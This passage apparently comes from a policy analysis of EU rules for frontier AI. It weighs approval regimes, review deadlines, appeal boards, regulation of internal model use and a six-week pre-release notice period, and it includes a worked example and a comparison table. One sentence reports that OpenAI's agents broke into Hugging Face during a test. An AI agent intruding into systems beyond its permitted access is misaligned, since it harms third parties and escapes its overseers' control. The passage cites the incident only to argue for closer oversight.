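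A time limit matters more for AI than for most products. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would almost triple in that time. Merger control is a better precedent. The Commission has 25 working days for its first review, and if it does not decide in time, the companies may go ahead. Such a rule for AI would prevent indefinite delay, but an understaffed authority would approve models by default.

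If the authority refused to approve a model, the company could challenge the refusal in the EU's General Court, which often takes more than a year to decide. By then the model would probably be obsolete. A board of appeal with technical members, like the one at the European Chemicals Agency, could order a new test within weeks. It would have to hear cases in secret when the dispute concerned details that could help an attacker.

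Internal use of models is the hardest part to regulate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. To cover such cases, lawmakers would have to narrow the exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8). They could require companies to get permission before letting a model above a certain capability work on their internal systems, or give a body like FAST the right to inspect such use. For a laboratory outside the EU, either rule would depend on the threat of losing access to the European market, and that threat would have little effect on a company that did not plan to sell the model there.

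### A fixed notice period

A notice period would be less drastic. The provider would have to submit its complete Model Report and give the AI Office access to the model a fixed time before release. Suppose the period is 30 working days, or six weeks, and the invented company plans to launch on 31 August. It submits the report on 31 July, once its external evaluators finish.

| | Present rules, under the Code | Notice period | Approval |
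|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence reaches the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Six weeks before release | With the application |
| If the authority does nothing | The company can launch | The company can launch after six weeks | No launch, unless the law treats silence as consent |
| Who has to act | The Commission, to stop the model | The Commission, to stop the model | The company, to obtain permission |
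| Earliest launch in the example | 31 August | 11 September | 11 September, or 2 October if questions stop the clock for three weeks |

Six weeks would be enough for two weeks of reading and four weeks of tests, provided that the AI Office had the staff and access from the first day. Notice would also prevent companies from submitting the full evidence only after release. It would delay the release by 11 days in this example, and the company could avoid the delay by finishing its tests earlier.

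If the tests neither established nor excluded a serious danger, the company could launch after the notice period, whereas under an approval rule the authority could withhold permission. Many results from current tests will be ambiguous in this way. A notice period therefore carries more risk of releasing dangerous models than an approval rule does, but less risk of blocking useful ones.

A notice period would be of little use if the Commission could not act during it. The amendment would have to confirm that the AI Office can test an unreleased model, extend the period once for stated reasons, and prohibit a release if it finds a serious risk. The Commission could then block models it had evidence against without having to certify all the others as safe.

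A revised Code of Practice could start part of this without an amendment by moving the deadline for the Model Report to six weeks before release, although companies that had not signed could ignore it and signatories could withdraw. Leading developers are pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Asking them to accept the earlier deadline would be an easy way to test how much outside scrutiny they want.

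Open-weight models would justify a longer period or an approval requirement, because the Commission can do little after a developer uploads the weights. But a developer with no business in Europe could still upload them from abroad, so a European rule would in practice constrain only developers with European business to lose.
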